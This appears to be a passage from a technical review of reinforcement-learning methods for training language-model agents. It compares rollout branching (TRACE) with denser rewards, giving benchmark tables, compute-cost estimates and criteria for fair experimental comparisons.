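Suppose a rollout failed, and its predicted chance of success was 40% after the second turn but only 2% after the fourth. Two continuations from the second turn have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 4% for two from the fourth, so the trainer should branch at the second turn. For a successful rollout, the value of branching is 1 − vᵏ, the chance that at least one of k continuations fails when each has a predicted chance v of success.

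Once the continuations finish, the trainer has a tree of attempts. Zou and colleagues use two update rules. In one of them, each branching point gets the average score of the branches below it, and the optimiser compares branches that share the same beginning. The rewards still come only from final outcomes, but different turns in the same episode can have different advantages.

Zou and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary GRPO and with a version that branches at random. These are the average scores:

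| Task | Model | GRPO | Random branching | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 8B | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 14B | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| Questions that need several searches | 8B | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| Questions that need several searches | 14B | 51.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Function calling over many turns | 8B | 43.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| Function calling over many turns | 14B | 46.1 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

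TRACE scores highest in every row, 1.1 to 2.8 points above GRPO. Random branching accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of that lead, so part of the benefit comes from comparing attempts that share a beginning. The consistency across tasks is encouraging, but the scores have no error ranges. As with other allocation methods, the share of mixed groups rose much more than accuracy. On mathematics with the smaller model, the share rose from 26.8% to 60.6%, while accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

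The budgets are only approximately equal, because Zou and colleagues count each continuation as half a rollout. By that count, 1,024 full rollouts and 2,048 continuations equal 2,048 rollouts, the same as GRPO's 256 prompts with eight rollouts each. In the function-calling runs, the branching points averaged near the middle of the episode, which supports the estimate for those runs. The small predictor took 2–3% of the running time. For the search questions, a partly correct answer could earn partial credit, so those results don't come from a strictly binary reward.

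TRACE does little for prompts with the lowest success rates. The first stage will usually skip a prompt with a predicted success rate of 1%, because a few rollouts are unlikely to produce a mixed group. If such a prompt does produce a success, the second stage assigns a high value to branching early in that attempt, where a new continuation will almost certainly add another failure to the many the prompt already has. Branching later, from a point where the model usually goes on to succeed, would produce more right answers for less compute, but the formula gives those points a low value.

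Zou and colleagues don't compare TRACE with a process reward, so their results can't show how much of a process reward's benefit could come from branching instead.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between extra rollouts and a denser reward should give both methods the same number of GPU-hours, or at least the same number of tokens, including those used to produce the scores. If the denser reward needs a trained scorer or human labels, the comparison should also count the work of training the scorer or collecting the labels. Each method should be tuned separately, because copying one method's settings to the other can determine which one performs better.

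Each method should have several training runs, because many of the differences above are smaller than two points. The final measure should be success at the real task, checked independently of the training reward.

| Study | Equal cost | Both methods tuned | Repeated training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Equal rollouts for the two rewards, but not for the two group sizes | No, both rewards use the main run's settings | No | Tests on held-out tasks |
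| Deng and colleagues | Compared by rollouts, with the added time measured | Several weights tried for the quality score, and published settings for the binary reward | Five runs | Simulated success, a check for cheating and a small test on a real robot |
| Niu and colleagues | GPU-hours reported but not equalised | Only the new method's settings explored | None reported | Held-out benchmarks |
| Zou and colleagues | Approximately equal rollouts | Shared settings | None reported | Held-out benchmarks |

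Deng and colleagues come closest, although they didn't tune the binary baseline as thoroughly as their own method. In their real-robot test, the quality reward produced six clean successes in 25 trials and the binary reward produced four in 25. These numbers are too small to show which reward works better.

An experiment that met all these conditions would test small and large groups, each with a binary and a denser reward, and train all four versions for the same number of GPU-hours. The AppWorld study tests three of the four combinations, using unequal amounts of compute. The robotics study tests all four, but reports the gain from the quality score at each group size without comparing across sizes.

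### Success rates and episode lengths that favour each method

Whether extra rollouts are practical depends on both the success rate and the rollout length. For a hard prompt, the number of tokens needed for a 90% chance of a mixed group is about 2.3 times the rollout length divided by the success rate. Half a million tokens are therefore enough for a prompt with a 5% success rate if each rollout takes 11,000 tokens, or for one with a success rate of about 0.5% if each rollout takes 1,000.

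CANOPY's run took about 2,690 GPU-hours, or 37 GPU-seconds per episode including the model updates. At that speed, the cost for one task in one training step would be:

| Success rate | Most information per rollout | Rollouts for a 90% chance of a mixed group | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 5 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 45 | 28 minutes |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 230 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 2,302 | 24 hours |

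When the success rate is between about 10% and 90%, a binary reward with groups of 16 or 32 is usually the better choice. Most groups then contain both successes and failures, and the studies above found little or no benefit from a denser reward at those sizes. Long episodes alone don't change this. CANOPY's episodes averaged more than 40 turns, but the untrained model already solved 22.8% of the held-out tasks under the same turn limit. In long episodes, branching may add a point or two.

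At success rates between about 1% and 10%, the choice depends on how much time and compute a rollout takes. For answers of a thousand tokens or so, groups of 45 to 230 are practical on at least some of the prompts, and a trainer can avoid designing and checking another reward. For slow simulations or episodes of ten thousand tokens or more, groups may have to stay near eight. A denser reward is easiest to justify in these cases, particularly if the environment already records something useful, such as contact forces or the number of tests passed.

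When the success rate is below about 1% for long episodes, or 0.1% for short ones, extra rollouts take too much compute to be a general solution. These thresholds are estimates based on the compute needed to get a group with both successes and failures, since none of these studies varied both the success rate and the episode length. A denser reward can help only if failed attempts can earn different scores even when none fully succeeds. VinePPO did not meet this condition on the hard graph task described earlier.

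Success rates also change during training, so a denser reward might be useful only at the start, while many groups still fail completely. Deng and colleagues tried to phase it out by reducing the weight of the quality score over time, and found no consistent improvement over keeping the weight fixed.
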